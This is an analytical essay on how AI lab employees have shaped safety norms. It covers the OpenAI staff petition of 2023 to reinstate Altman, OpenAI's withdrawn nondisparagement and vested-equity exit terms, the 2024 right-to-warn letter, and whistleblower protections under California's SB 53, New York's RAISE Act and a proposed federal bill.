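In the petition, which appeared on Monday, employees wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for everyone at OpenAI. They said they would do so "imminently" unless the whole board resigned, appointed two new lead independent directors, and reinstated Altman and Greg Brockman. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces much of the text. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI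 board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati signed first, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), which draws on a book by the journalist Karen Hao. Sutskever, who had helped make the decision to remove Altman three days earlier, also signed.

Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, while D'Angelo kept his. The new directors were Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and the economist Lawrence Summers, both of whom Fortune (2023) described as more investor-friendly. Altman and Brockman did not return to the board at first, and Altman accepted an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm found "a breakdown in trust" between him and the old board, according to a summary quoted by Fortune (2024), but concluded that his conduct did not require his removal. Altman rejoined the board in March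 2024.

OpenAI's staff did not get everything they asked for, but they got far more than Google's did in 2026. One reason is that they would have risked unusually little by leaving. Microsoft had promised them all jobs, and Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, publicly offered to match the pay of anyone who joined his company. The other reason is that OpenAI's investors wanted the same thing as its staff. Unlike Google's protesters, who wanted their company to give up business, OpenAI's staff were asking the board to protect the company's value.

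It is hard to separate the staff's influence from the investors'. The board had resisted the investors all weekend and appointed Shear over their objections. It gave way only after the petition, which suggests that pressure from the staff was decisive. But their threat to leave would have been much less believable without Microsoft's offer.

### Why they signed

Much of the evidence on motives comes from witnesses in Musk's lawsuit, which went to trial in spring 2026. The jury found for OpenAI, chiefly because Musk had waited too long to sue (Tolomia, 2026, *Sam Altman beat Elon Musk in the AI world’s biggest courtroom battle*). The jury therefore didn't have to decide whether the old board was right about Altman.

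The petition's signatories were plainly angry at the board. They called the directors incapable of overseeing OpenAI, and complained that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever confirmed that Toner had said something similar, even more directly. She was replying to executives who had just warned the directors that OpenAI would not survive without Altman, and that its destruction would betray the mission. Her reply is defensible as a reading of a charity's duties, because a nonprofit founded to benefit humanity has no obligation to keep a particular company alive. Sutskever allowed that she could be right in some extreme circumstances, though he thought she was wrong in these. But employees had heard of no extreme circumstances, only that their chief executive was insufficiently candid, and then that a director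 could accept the end of their company.

Shear, the board's own appointee, threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Sutskever had not expected staff to "feel strongly either way", and he now thinks the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. A fuller explanation on the Friday Altman was fired might well have led fewer employees to sign the petition.

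Loyalty to Altman moved some people. Brockman and the three researchers took a risk by quitting before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. Many employees posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on social media, and The Guardian quoted a researcher who said, "This is not a civil war." Altman's side also tried to win people over. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported from the trial that McCauley testified the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup".

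Murati and Sutskever signed even though they had supplied most of the case against Altman, so loyalty can't explain their signatures. Murati still told the court that he had been "creating chaos" and was at times deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Both say they feared that OpenAI would collapse. Murati repeated in June 2026 that it would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly, in remarks that 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) took from a Bloomberg report. Toner gave a less flattering account, testifying that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew and did not realise that she was the wind.

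The fear was reasonable but somewhat circular. OpenAI was in danger mainly because its staff might leave, so each employee had to guess what the others would do. Someone who thought the board had a point, but expected 700 colleagues to go to Microsoft, still had good reason to sign.

The same uncertainty made refusing awkward. People who hesitated received "imploring calls and messages from colleagues", according to a New Yorker investigation excerpted on Readwise. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who did not sign, also reported pressure. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *OpenAI #8*, thinks many employees signed because they feared the consequences of refusing, and he notes how many of the holdouts had left within about six months. There were only 23 holdouts, and some may have left because they disliked the company's direction, so their departures are better evidence that the petition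 overstated staff unity than that the company retaliated.

### The tender offer

Employees also had money at stake that week. Before the dismissal, Thrive had been preparing to lead a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Investors would buy up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more, from employees and other holders, according to The Information. If current staff had sold all $1 billion of that stock, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each.

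Suppose an engineer owned 0.001% of OpenAI. Her stake was worth $860,000 at the tender price, so selling half would have given her $430,000 in cash before tax and left her with a stake worth $430,000. If the sale fell through and investors later valued OpenAI, with half its staff gone, at $20 billion, she would have had no cash and a $200,000 stake that she could not easily sell. The dismissal could have cost her $660,000.

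The New Yorker reported that within hours of Altman's firing, Thrive put its investment on hold and suggested that it would go ahead only if he returned. Employees who knew this could work out that their payout depended on his return. After he returned, The Information reported that the share sale was back on track and should close the following month.

Moving to Microsoft might not have saved the engineer's stake. An employee who cared only about money would therefore have wanted to threaten to leave without having to do so. The petition made that possible because signing it did not commit any individual to leaving. The board gave in before the signatories had to act, so it is unclear how many of the 747 would have left.

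The testimony probably understates the financial motive, because few people would tell a jury that they signed for the money. Sutskever swore that he was not worried about losing his equity that weekend, and his lawyer stopped him from saying what it was worth. In May 2026 he estimated his stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). He is not a neutral witness, but he voted to dismiss Altman while holding a stake in the company, which makes his denial more believable than most.

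Money alone would probably have produced a large majority without the anger or the wave of early resignations. Support for the petition was so lopsided because nearly every motive favored signing. An employee who adored Altman, one who distrusted him but wanted to save the company, and one who had planned to buy a house with money from the tender offer all had reason to sign.

### Safety researchers on both sides

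Only 23 people did not sign, so most of OpenAI's safety staff very probably did. According to a Business Insider report reprinted in SarkariForms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing the world for highly capable AI, told the jury she signed because she feared that OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Mądry, whose job was to assess catastrophic risks, had resigned in support of Altman before the petition existed. Aschenbrenner agreed with the signatories that the board should go, but objected that they had not demanded an independent replacement. The petition did ask for two independent directors, so he presumably doubted that they would be independent enough.

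A lab's staff, and even its safety staff, are therefore not a single group that will defend safety norms whenever they get the chance. These researchers mostly shared the aim of reducing AI risk but disagreed that weekend about how to do it. The directors thought safety required a board able to dismiss a chief executive it could not trust, while Campbell thought it required keeping OpenAI's researchers out of Microsoft. Sutskever told the court in 2026 that "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure", which fairly summarizes why someone might care about the mission and still sign away the structure.

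The structure was nevertheless itself a safety norm. OpenAI had promised in writing that people with no financial stake could overrule its leaders. When the board used this power, putting the company's value at risk, staff and investors reversed the decision within five days. Employees thus helped make the norm fail at the third step of the four-step scale.

### What former staff say changed

Campbell testified that the directors who joined after the crisis lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who left, and that the company was turning from research towards products. In 2024, OpenAI closed its two long-term safety teams, and Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had jointly led one of them, left the company. Campbell said that about half of her own team, including her, left OpenAI when the team closed. She also said that Musk's own lab, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety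 than OpenAI did.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, who could no longer threaten to quit, asked the court to hear them in Musk's lawsuit (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). One of them called Altman a "person of low integrity", which is close to what the old board had been trying to say.

The board has also changed. According to Courthouse News, Altman was one of the nonprofit's eight directors by the time of the trial, and seven of the eight also sat on the board of the for-profit company they were supposed to oversee. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee.

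## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested shares

Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing staff that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined in 2022, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign the agreement. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox that May, and within a week OpenAI began to withdraw them. The twelve former employees who criticised OpenAI in court in 2025 would have risked far more by doing so before the terms were withdrawn.

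### The terms

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit units, which gave holders a claim on the company's future profits. The units vested over time as shares do, and employees tended to think of vested units as pay they had already earned. But they could turn units into cash only at a tender offer, and OpenAI decided when to hold one.

OpenAI's power over employees' vested units came from the incorporation documents of the holding company that managed staff equity. Under these documents, anyone who left and did not sign a "general release" within 60 days lost their vested units. OpenAI could also reduce a dismissed employee's vested units to zero, and it had complete discretion over who took part in tender offers.

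A general release is usually a promise not to sue, and a new recruit who noticed the phrase would probably have expected nothing more. But OpenAI gave departing employees a much longer agreement. According to Piper's first article, quoted in Willison (2024), it forbade them from criticising OpenAI "for the rest of their lives" and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. In return, the company offered only the units they had already earned.

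OpenAI also pressed departing employees to sign quickly. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days, although the incorporation documents allowed 60. When one person asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that this was true for everyone.

Most people signed. When one former employee refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him instead that he could not join future tender offers. For someone with no other way to sell, this was nearly as bad. It also let OpenAI punish a critic without taking away any units, by leaving him out of the next sale.

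CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reported that OpenAI could also force former employees, at any time, to give up their units for "fair market value". On OpenAI's instructions, former employees had told the tax authorities that each grant of units had a fair market value of $0, and they worried that the company might pay them nothing. A court might well have rejected a $0 valuation, since investors were paying large sums for the same units, but testing this would have required someone to sue OpenAI.

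### How an unused threat can silence people

OpenAI has consistently said that it never cancelled anyone's vested units, and no known case contradicts this. But the threat could still have worked. Suppose a researcher leaves with vested units worth $2 million, roughly what TIME says Kokotajlo stood to lose, and these make up 85% of her family's wealth. Losing them would leave the family with about $353,000.

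She wants to publish an article criticising OpenAI's safety testing, and would give up $50,000 to do so. If she cared only about her average loss, she would publish as long as the chance of OpenAI cancelling her $2 million of units was below 2.5%, because 2.5% of $2 million is $50,000. Most people are more cautious when nearly everything they own is at stake. Economists often model this by assuming that halving a person's wealth hurts equally whether they are rich or poor. Suppose her total wealth is W, she would have R left without the units, and the chance of losing them is p. Under this assumption, she would value the gamble the same as having W^(1−p) × R^p for certain, and would pay up to the difference between W and that amount to avoid the risk.

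| Chance of losing the units | Average loss | What she would pay to avoid the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20,000 | $44,000 |
| 2% | $40,000 | $88,000 |
| 10% | $200,000 | $407,000 |
| 25% | $500,000 | $889,000 |

On these assumptions, she keeps quiet if she thinks the chance of losing her units is above about 1.1%. If 300 former employees reason the same way and each puts the chance at 2%, none of them publishes anything and OpenAI never has to cancel a unit. The absence of cancellations is therefore weak evidence about whether the clause kept former employees quiet.

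The secrecy clause made the risk harder to judge, because former employees could not lawfully tell one another how the company had treated them. Exclusion from tender offers probably worried them more than cancellation of their shares did. An excluded holder would lose less, since she might still sell after an IPO, but exclusion was more likely because OpenAI could do it much more easily.

No one can say how many people the clause silenced. Some former employees had no wish to criticise OpenAI, and others may have signed without noticing the clause.

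### Kokotajlo's refusal and the May 2024 reversal

Kokotajlo explained his decision in reply to a forum post by simeon_c, who wanted to raise money to compensate him. He estimated that he had given up equity worth at least 85% of his family's net worth. He said he had "wanted to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future", though he did not yet know what he would say and was a bit scared of media attention. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining but had agreed to no new ones.

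Piper's first article appeared on 17 May, days after Sutskever and Leike announced they were leaving. OpenAI responded that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign exit agreements. Futurism noted that this seemed to contradict Kokotajlo, who believed he had given up his equity. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI threatened to cancel his equity but never did.

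Altman apologised the next day. "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop", he wrote. He said he had not known about the provision and that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI. He also said the company had been fixing its exit paperwork for about a month, and invited former employees worried about old agreements to contact him. The offer was limited because each person had to ask the chief executive for permission to criticise him.

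On 22 May Piper published the documents themselves. Altman had signed the incorporation papers in April 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter telling departing employees about the 60-day condition, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the nondisparagement agreement. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier.

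The signatures don't prove that Altman lied, because executives sometimes sign long legal documents without reading every clause. But OpenAI put the condition in its letters to departing employees, and its representatives were enforcing the deadlines by email that spring, so at least some people at the company understood the policy well enough to use it.

In a 23 May memo to former employees, OpenAI said it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not the person had signed the exit agreement, and that it would not enforce the nondisparagement terms, according to CNBC. OpenAI also removed the nondisparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork. A spokesperson said, "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now".

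When OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement clauses, it made an exception for mutual clauses, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described the release as covering "a majority" of former staff. Senior employees were the most likely to have negotiated mutual terms, so the exception may have kept some of the best-informed critics silent.

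### The second reversal, over share sales

The memo did not mention tender offers. In late May, a former employee wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it would exclude anyone from a sale, or force anyone to sell, "under any circumstances". He had received no answer by the time CNBC published its report on 11 June. Another employee, who had just resigned, wrote in one of OpenAI's main Slack channels that "my trust in them has been completely broken". He asked Altman how anyone could trust him to develop powerful AI responsibly when he had failed at the more basic task of not threatening departing staff.

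They had reason to ask, because in at least two earlier sales current employees could sell up to $10 million of units and former employees only $2 million, usually months later. Those who had joined competitors had to sell through separate private deals. OpenAI said the law required it to give all participants in a tender offer the same information, which could include confidential financial data and details of its negotiations with Microsoft. That is a fair reason to keep a rival's employees out of a sale, but it does not explain why an unemployed former researcher should have a lower limit. OpenAI also told CNBC that it had offered all eligible holders the same price, wherever they worked and whatever they had signed.

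About a week later, the company reversed most of these policies too. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported that current and former staff would have the same sale limit, that people at competitors could take part in sales, and that OpenAI would no longer force anyone to sell at fair market value. Current employees would still have priority if holders wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy.

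### Regulators and senators

OpenAI's promises to former staff did not settle whether the old agreements had been legal. A US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule bars companies from impeding reports of possible securities violations to the agency. Anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint in June 2024, which their lawyers summarised in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). The whistleblowers alleged that the nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that staff needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also objected to the secrecy of the agreements and to a waiver of the rewards Congress had created for whistleblowers. They asked the SEC to inspect every such contract, fine OpenAI for each improper one, and make it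 tell all past and present staff about their rights.

OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency. The Washington Post reported in July that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. No public enforcement action appears to have followed.

In a letter of 22 July (U.S. Senate, 2024), Brian Schatz and four other senators asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent nondisparagement agreements. They also asked it to give up any other means of penalising critics, such as excluding them from tender offers. Kwon confirmed the first point in his reply of 31 July. He responded to the second only by repeating that OpenAI would not cancel vested units, even though the company had told staff in June that it was changing the sale rules.

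On 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI for copies of the revised agreements and the number of employees who had sought permission to disclose information to federal authorities. The same day, Altman posted that OpenAI had voided its right to cancel former employees' equity, "although it was never used". Grassley's office told The Washington Post (2024) that OpenAI had not yet handed over the documents his staff had requested in July.

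In another letter, sent on 8 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked which would prevail if the employee handbook conflicted with someone's signed agreement (U.S. Senate, 2024). The question was sensible because OpenAI had put its new protections in a handbook and memos, which a company can revise more easily than a contract.

### Anthropic's severance terms

The dispute soon reached Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI to build a more careful lab. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in 2024 that Anthropic had routinely included nondisparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said this conflicted with the company's mission and that Anthropic had been removing the terms since 1 June. People who had signed them could now disclose that they had, and Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone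 raising safety concerns. Like OpenAI, it would still honour mutual nondisparagement agreements.

McCandlish stressed that Anthropic had never tied such terms to vested equity. The difference is important because an employee who declined Anthropic's agreement lost a payment the company had no duty to make, while one who declined OpenAI's risked losing pay they had already earned. Nanda, an AI safety researcher who left Anthropic in 2022 after six months, signed its agreement in exchange for cash. He later wrote that he had undervalued his ability to speak freely and had not seriously considered declining. Anthropic released him from the agreement when he asked.

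The two companies had been similar on secrecy, though. McCandlish said that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where McCandlish posted, replied that the agreements he had seen were perfectly clear and prohibited any mention of the nondisparagement clause. Anthropic had withdrawn the terms either way, but if Habryka is right, its admission understated how strictly the agreements had required secrecy.

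### Exit and share-sale terms since then

OpenAI first applied its new sale rules in December 2024, when the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy $1.6 billion of stock. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*, reported that about 400 current and former staff could each sell up to $10 million, provided they had received their units more than two years earlier. Anthropic's founders apparently qualified. But eligible holders had $2 billion of stock to sell, more than SoftBank had offered to buy, and OpenAI guaranteed the full $10 million only to current employees. It guaranteed former employees $2 million. These guarantees matched the old limits, and former employees would bear any shortfall.

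Former staff have kept their access to later share sales. In August, Fortune (2025) reported that current and former employees planned to sell about $6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. The sale closed in October at about $6.6 billion, with more than 600 sellers and a limit of $30 million each, according to Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026). In August 2026, OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*.

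People who leave early can still hold shares they cannot sell. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, with about $700,000 of shares that he cannot sell until after an IPO and its lock-up. "So I'm just stuck," he said in *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026). The morning after he left, he posted that the leading labs were overvalued and advised former colleagues to sell while they could. A researcher in his position before May 2024 would have been unwise to post this. However, Ho was criticising the company's valuation, and OpenAI might react differently to a former employee who attacked its safety testing.

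A company can exclude people from share sales only while it is private. Staff at Google and Meta can sell vested shares on the stock market without their employer's help. Anthropic's former staff could sell only through company-run sales such as its April 2026 tender offer, but since its IPO in November they only have to wait for the lock-up to end. OpenAI is the main lab where the threat of exclusion could in principle return.

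Nondisparagement clauses can also appear in contracts that people sign when they join, such as the lifelong clause that Sofia Liguori disclosed at Google DeepMind. DeepMind kept that clause for more than two years after OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly called their own a mistake, so the norm against such clauses evidently did not spread to every lab by imitation.

### Why OpenAI gave way

The norm was that a lab should not use pay its staff have already earned to stop them criticising it. Employees demanded this, and OpenAI adopted it in writing in May and June 2024, which meets the first two steps of the scale. It also meets the third, though OpenAI gave up little. The company lost its leverage over people who went on to criticise it in court and in the press, and it let employees of its competitors sell their OpenAI shares. The evidence for the fourth step is good but incomplete. Kokotajlo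 had left before the policy changed, many other critics have left since, and former staff were still selling shares in August 2026. Few other demands by AI lab staff have lasted as well.

The sequence of events suggests that pressure mattered, although OpenAI might have dropped the clause without any protest, since it says it was already correcting the paperwork. On 18 May Altman offered to help individuals who contacted him. Five days later, after the documents appeared, OpenAI released most former staff at once. It changed the sale rules only after another month of complaints and press coverage.

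Secrecy protected the policy only as long as everyone signed. Kokotajlo had refused and could confirm this publicly, which gave a reporter a lead. The documents then made the policy very hard to defend. When the board accused Altman of a lack of candour in November 2023, it offered no examples, and the staff sided with him. Six months later, employees could read the clause and see who had signed it.

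The threat also applied to every employee with vested units, including researchers who thought safety concerns were overblown, because they would all leave OpenAI one day. Larry Albukerk, who helps technology workers sell shares in private companies, told CNBC that "employees are going to become ex-employees". Safety staff therefore had the support of the capability researchers whom OpenAI most needed to keep. The company also had to keep recruiting, and it paid largely in units. A recruit who doubted that vested units were safe would want more cash.

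Most importantly, OpenAI could drop the clause without delaying a model or turning down a customer. The clause was also legally weak. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". The Google staff who opposed the Pentagon contract in 2026 had none of these advantages.

OpenAI's concession lets former employees say that they distrust its safety work, but confidentiality terms like those Kokotajlo accepted on joining can still stop them from publishing the test results or internal messages that would show why. In June 2024, he and others addressed this problem in an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public.

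## The 2024 right-to-warn letter and the protections that followed

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested shares, thirteen current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current lab employee to sign by name. Six people signed anonymously, all from OpenAI, including the four who still worked there. That no current OpenAI employee signed by name, even after the company's apologies that May, suggests that at least some staff still feared reprisals. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, endorsed the letter, as did Stuart Russell.

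The signatories argued that labs had private information about what their models could do, how well their safeguards worked and how serious the risks were, but only weak duties to share any of it with governments. They did not expect labs to share it voluntarily, because labs profit from avoiding oversight, and they did not think special corporate structures would solve the problem. (OpenAI's nonprofit board was the best-known structure of this kind, and staff and investors had overruled it in November 2023.) Employees were therefore among the few people who could warn the public, but their confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the company itself.

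Ordinary whistleblower law did not help much, because it mostly protects people who report illegal activity. In 2024 a lab could legally release a powerful model without testing it for dangerous abilities, so a researcher who warned a regulator about such a release would have had no violation to report.

The signatories asked labs to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not forbid staff to criticise it over risks, or punish critics by interfering with pay they have already earned.
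2. The company will let current and former staff report concerns anonymously to its board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation, in a way that lets staff check that the process really is anonymous.
3. The company will support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. The company will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about a risk after other processes have failed.

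Casey Newton's newsletter Platformer complained in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that the group accused OpenAI of recklessness but gave few details. The signatories could answer that the confidentiality agreements they were protesting kept them from saying more, but readers still had to take the accusation largely on trust.

### Warning without leaking

William Saunders, a signatory who had resigned from OpenAI that February, explained the principles in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He distinguished trade secrets, which would help a rival copy a system, from the much larger category of confidential information, which can include anything a company has not published. If managers say in a meeting that they do not care whether their system treats people fairly, an employee who repeats this outside the company breaks confidentiality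 but reveals nothing about how the technology works.

This distinction protects trade secrets under the principle of open criticism but not under the last-resort principle, which Saunders describes as covering all confidential information related to a concern. An employee could publish details of a training method, or of a security flaw that might let someone steal a model, and call it a warning. Publishing the security flaw could itself cause the harm the employee was warning about.

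The signatories had partly anticipated this objection. They accepted that people raising concerns should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. Saunders imagines an employee who reports a concern and waits the 30 days company policy allows for a reply. When none comes, she speaks to a reporter and reveals as little as she can. He contrasts her with someone who ignores the process and posts an angry message containing intellectual property, which the principle would not cover.

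But the signatories left it to the employee to decide whether a process was adequate and whether it had failed. In June 2024 no lab had the full process they described, so on a literal reading any employee could have gone straight to the press. The signatories may have meant this as an incentive, since a lab worried about leaks could remove most of the excuse for them by building the process.

That September, Saunders told a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee that for long periods OpenAI had security weaknesses that would have let him, or hundreds of other engineers, steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He did not explain how, and his testimony shows that an insider can warn people about a security problem without giving a thief much help. A warning about a weakness that still existed would be harder to phrase safely, so an employee would need a confidential way to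 report it to someone outside the company.

### What the labs adopted

Labs have done most about the right to criticise. OpenAI and Anthropic released most former staff from their nondisparagement terms in 2024. Anthropic also promised, in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, that no such clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. Google DeepMind was still only considering changes to its lifelong clause in late 2026. Meta enforced a nondisparagement clause in March 2025, when it persuaded an arbitrator to order a former executive to stop promoting her critical memoir because of a severance agreement she had signed years earlier. Her book was mostly not about AI, but an AI researcher with a similar agreement would have good reason to be careful.

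The results on anonymous reporting are more mixed. OpenAI responded to the letter by pointing to its anonymous hotline, and it published a Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of the same month let staff anonymously report violations to the executive in charge of the policy, and Anthropic promised a way to pass such reports to its board. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven companies in its AI Safety Index. It gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, but found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full.

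These arrangements lack two things the signatories wanted. The first is an independent organisation that receives reports at the same time as the board, so that nobody at the company can suppress them. Saunders's example of a bad system is a phone line to a single director who can identify the caller and keep an embarrassing report quiet. The second is anonymity that staff can verify, which is difficult for any lab to provide. If only five people ran a test, a report that someone cut it short probably came from one of them, however good the reporting software is.

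None of the four labs appears to have adopted the principle of open criticism in full. The closest equivalent is the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025 and Meta refused to sign. The code lists some signs of a healthy attitude to risk, such as telling staff each year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against people who take information about severe risks to the authorities. The 2024 letter also called for staff to be free to speak to the public.

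None of the labs appears to have accepted the last-resort principle either. Their reluctance is understandable, because accepting it would let each employee judge when the lab's procedures had failed. But they also have not built the complete reporting process that would have made the principle mostly unnecessary.

### Whom California protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, provides some of the whistleblower protections that the labs had not. The 2025 law also requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. The title of *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies check the companies' claims with help from employees who report false ones.

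LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* distinguishes two levels of protection. Under one, any employee may report a violation of the law, which now includes SB 53 itself. A large developer violates SB 53 if it fails to follow its own published framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Staff can therefore help enforce part of a voluntary safety framework. For example, if an engineer knows that her employer skipped a test it had promised to run, she can tell the authorities, and the company may not punish her for it.

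A smaller group, called covered employees, may also report dangers that break no law. They are the people "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Read broadly, this could include everyone who works on information security. A narrow reading might leave only a few members of the safety team, and a court may have to decide. To be protected, a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

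- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user.

Covered employees may take such concerns to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. No contract, including a confidentiality agreement, may forbid this. The list does not include journalists or independent safety organisations.

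Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the company must give the person who made the report monthly updates. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except anyone accused in the report. The legislature thus required much of the internal part of the anonymous process that the signatories had wanted.

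### Two researchers with different protection

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco tests a large developer's models for dangerous knowledge of biology. She finds that a new model gives expert-level help with making a pathogen, and she thinks an attacker could use it to kill thousands of people in one outbreak. Her managers plan to release it next week. SB 53 very probably protects her if she tells the Attorney General, because assessing this risk is her job, the danger involves a biological weapon, and the possible death toll is far above 50. She does not have to prove an attack will happen. If the company had promised in its framework to hold back such a model, any colleague who learned of the release could also report the broken promise.

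An engineer at the same company studies the medical advice its chatbot gives and estimates that the next version will recommend wrong drug doses often enough to kill 200 people in a year. SB 53 protects a warning that a single autonomous cyberattack could kill 51 people, but he could not report his estimate as a catastrophic risk. The patients would die in separate incidents, and bad medical advice is not one of the three kinds of conduct in the law. If the company has broken no other law, neither SB 53 nor California's general whistleblower statute protects him.

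A danger of the kind the law covers can still be too small to qualify. LawAI points out that, under the law's wording, a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify. A model that broke into other companies' computers and caused $300 million of damage would not qualify either. Such figures can be very hard to estimate for a new technology, and an employee who is unsure whether a danger qualifies may keep quiet.

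The law also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, so it does little to help Google employees who fear how the Pentagon will use Gemini under its "any lawful purpose" contract.

Limiting protection in this way has some justification, because specialists are more likely to be right about catastrophic risks, and an Attorney General's office with few AI experts could struggle to handle many weak reports. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. Excluding contractors is particularly hard to defend, because labs often hire them to attack models in search of flaws, and they may be the first to see a danger.

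Enforcement is another weakness. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, which a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in roughly every ten minutes. The prospect of a lawsuit is a better deterrent. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway, and a court can award damages or order the company to stop retaliating. But the Attorney General has no clear power to act on a danger that breaks no law, so the researcher who reports the pathogen might keep her job and still see the company release the model.

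### New York, Congress and Europe

The original draft of the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI, included a section protecting employees and contractors who reported safety risks, but legislators later removed that section. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the sponsor, Alex Bores, explained that existing state labour law already covered most or all of the same conduct.

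He had a good argument, because New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. LawAI notes that significant harm to a single person can be enough. The engineer worried about drug doses would be much better protected in New York than in San Francisco, but most major developers are in California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the RAISE Act takes effect only on 1 January 2027. Developers will then have 72 hours to report most safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California, so an employee will know much sooner whether a company has missed the deadline.

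In Congress, Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls it the strongest proposal so far. The bill would protect private-sector AI staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Federal law has used this standard for decades, but only for government employees. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force whistleblower disputes into private arbitration.

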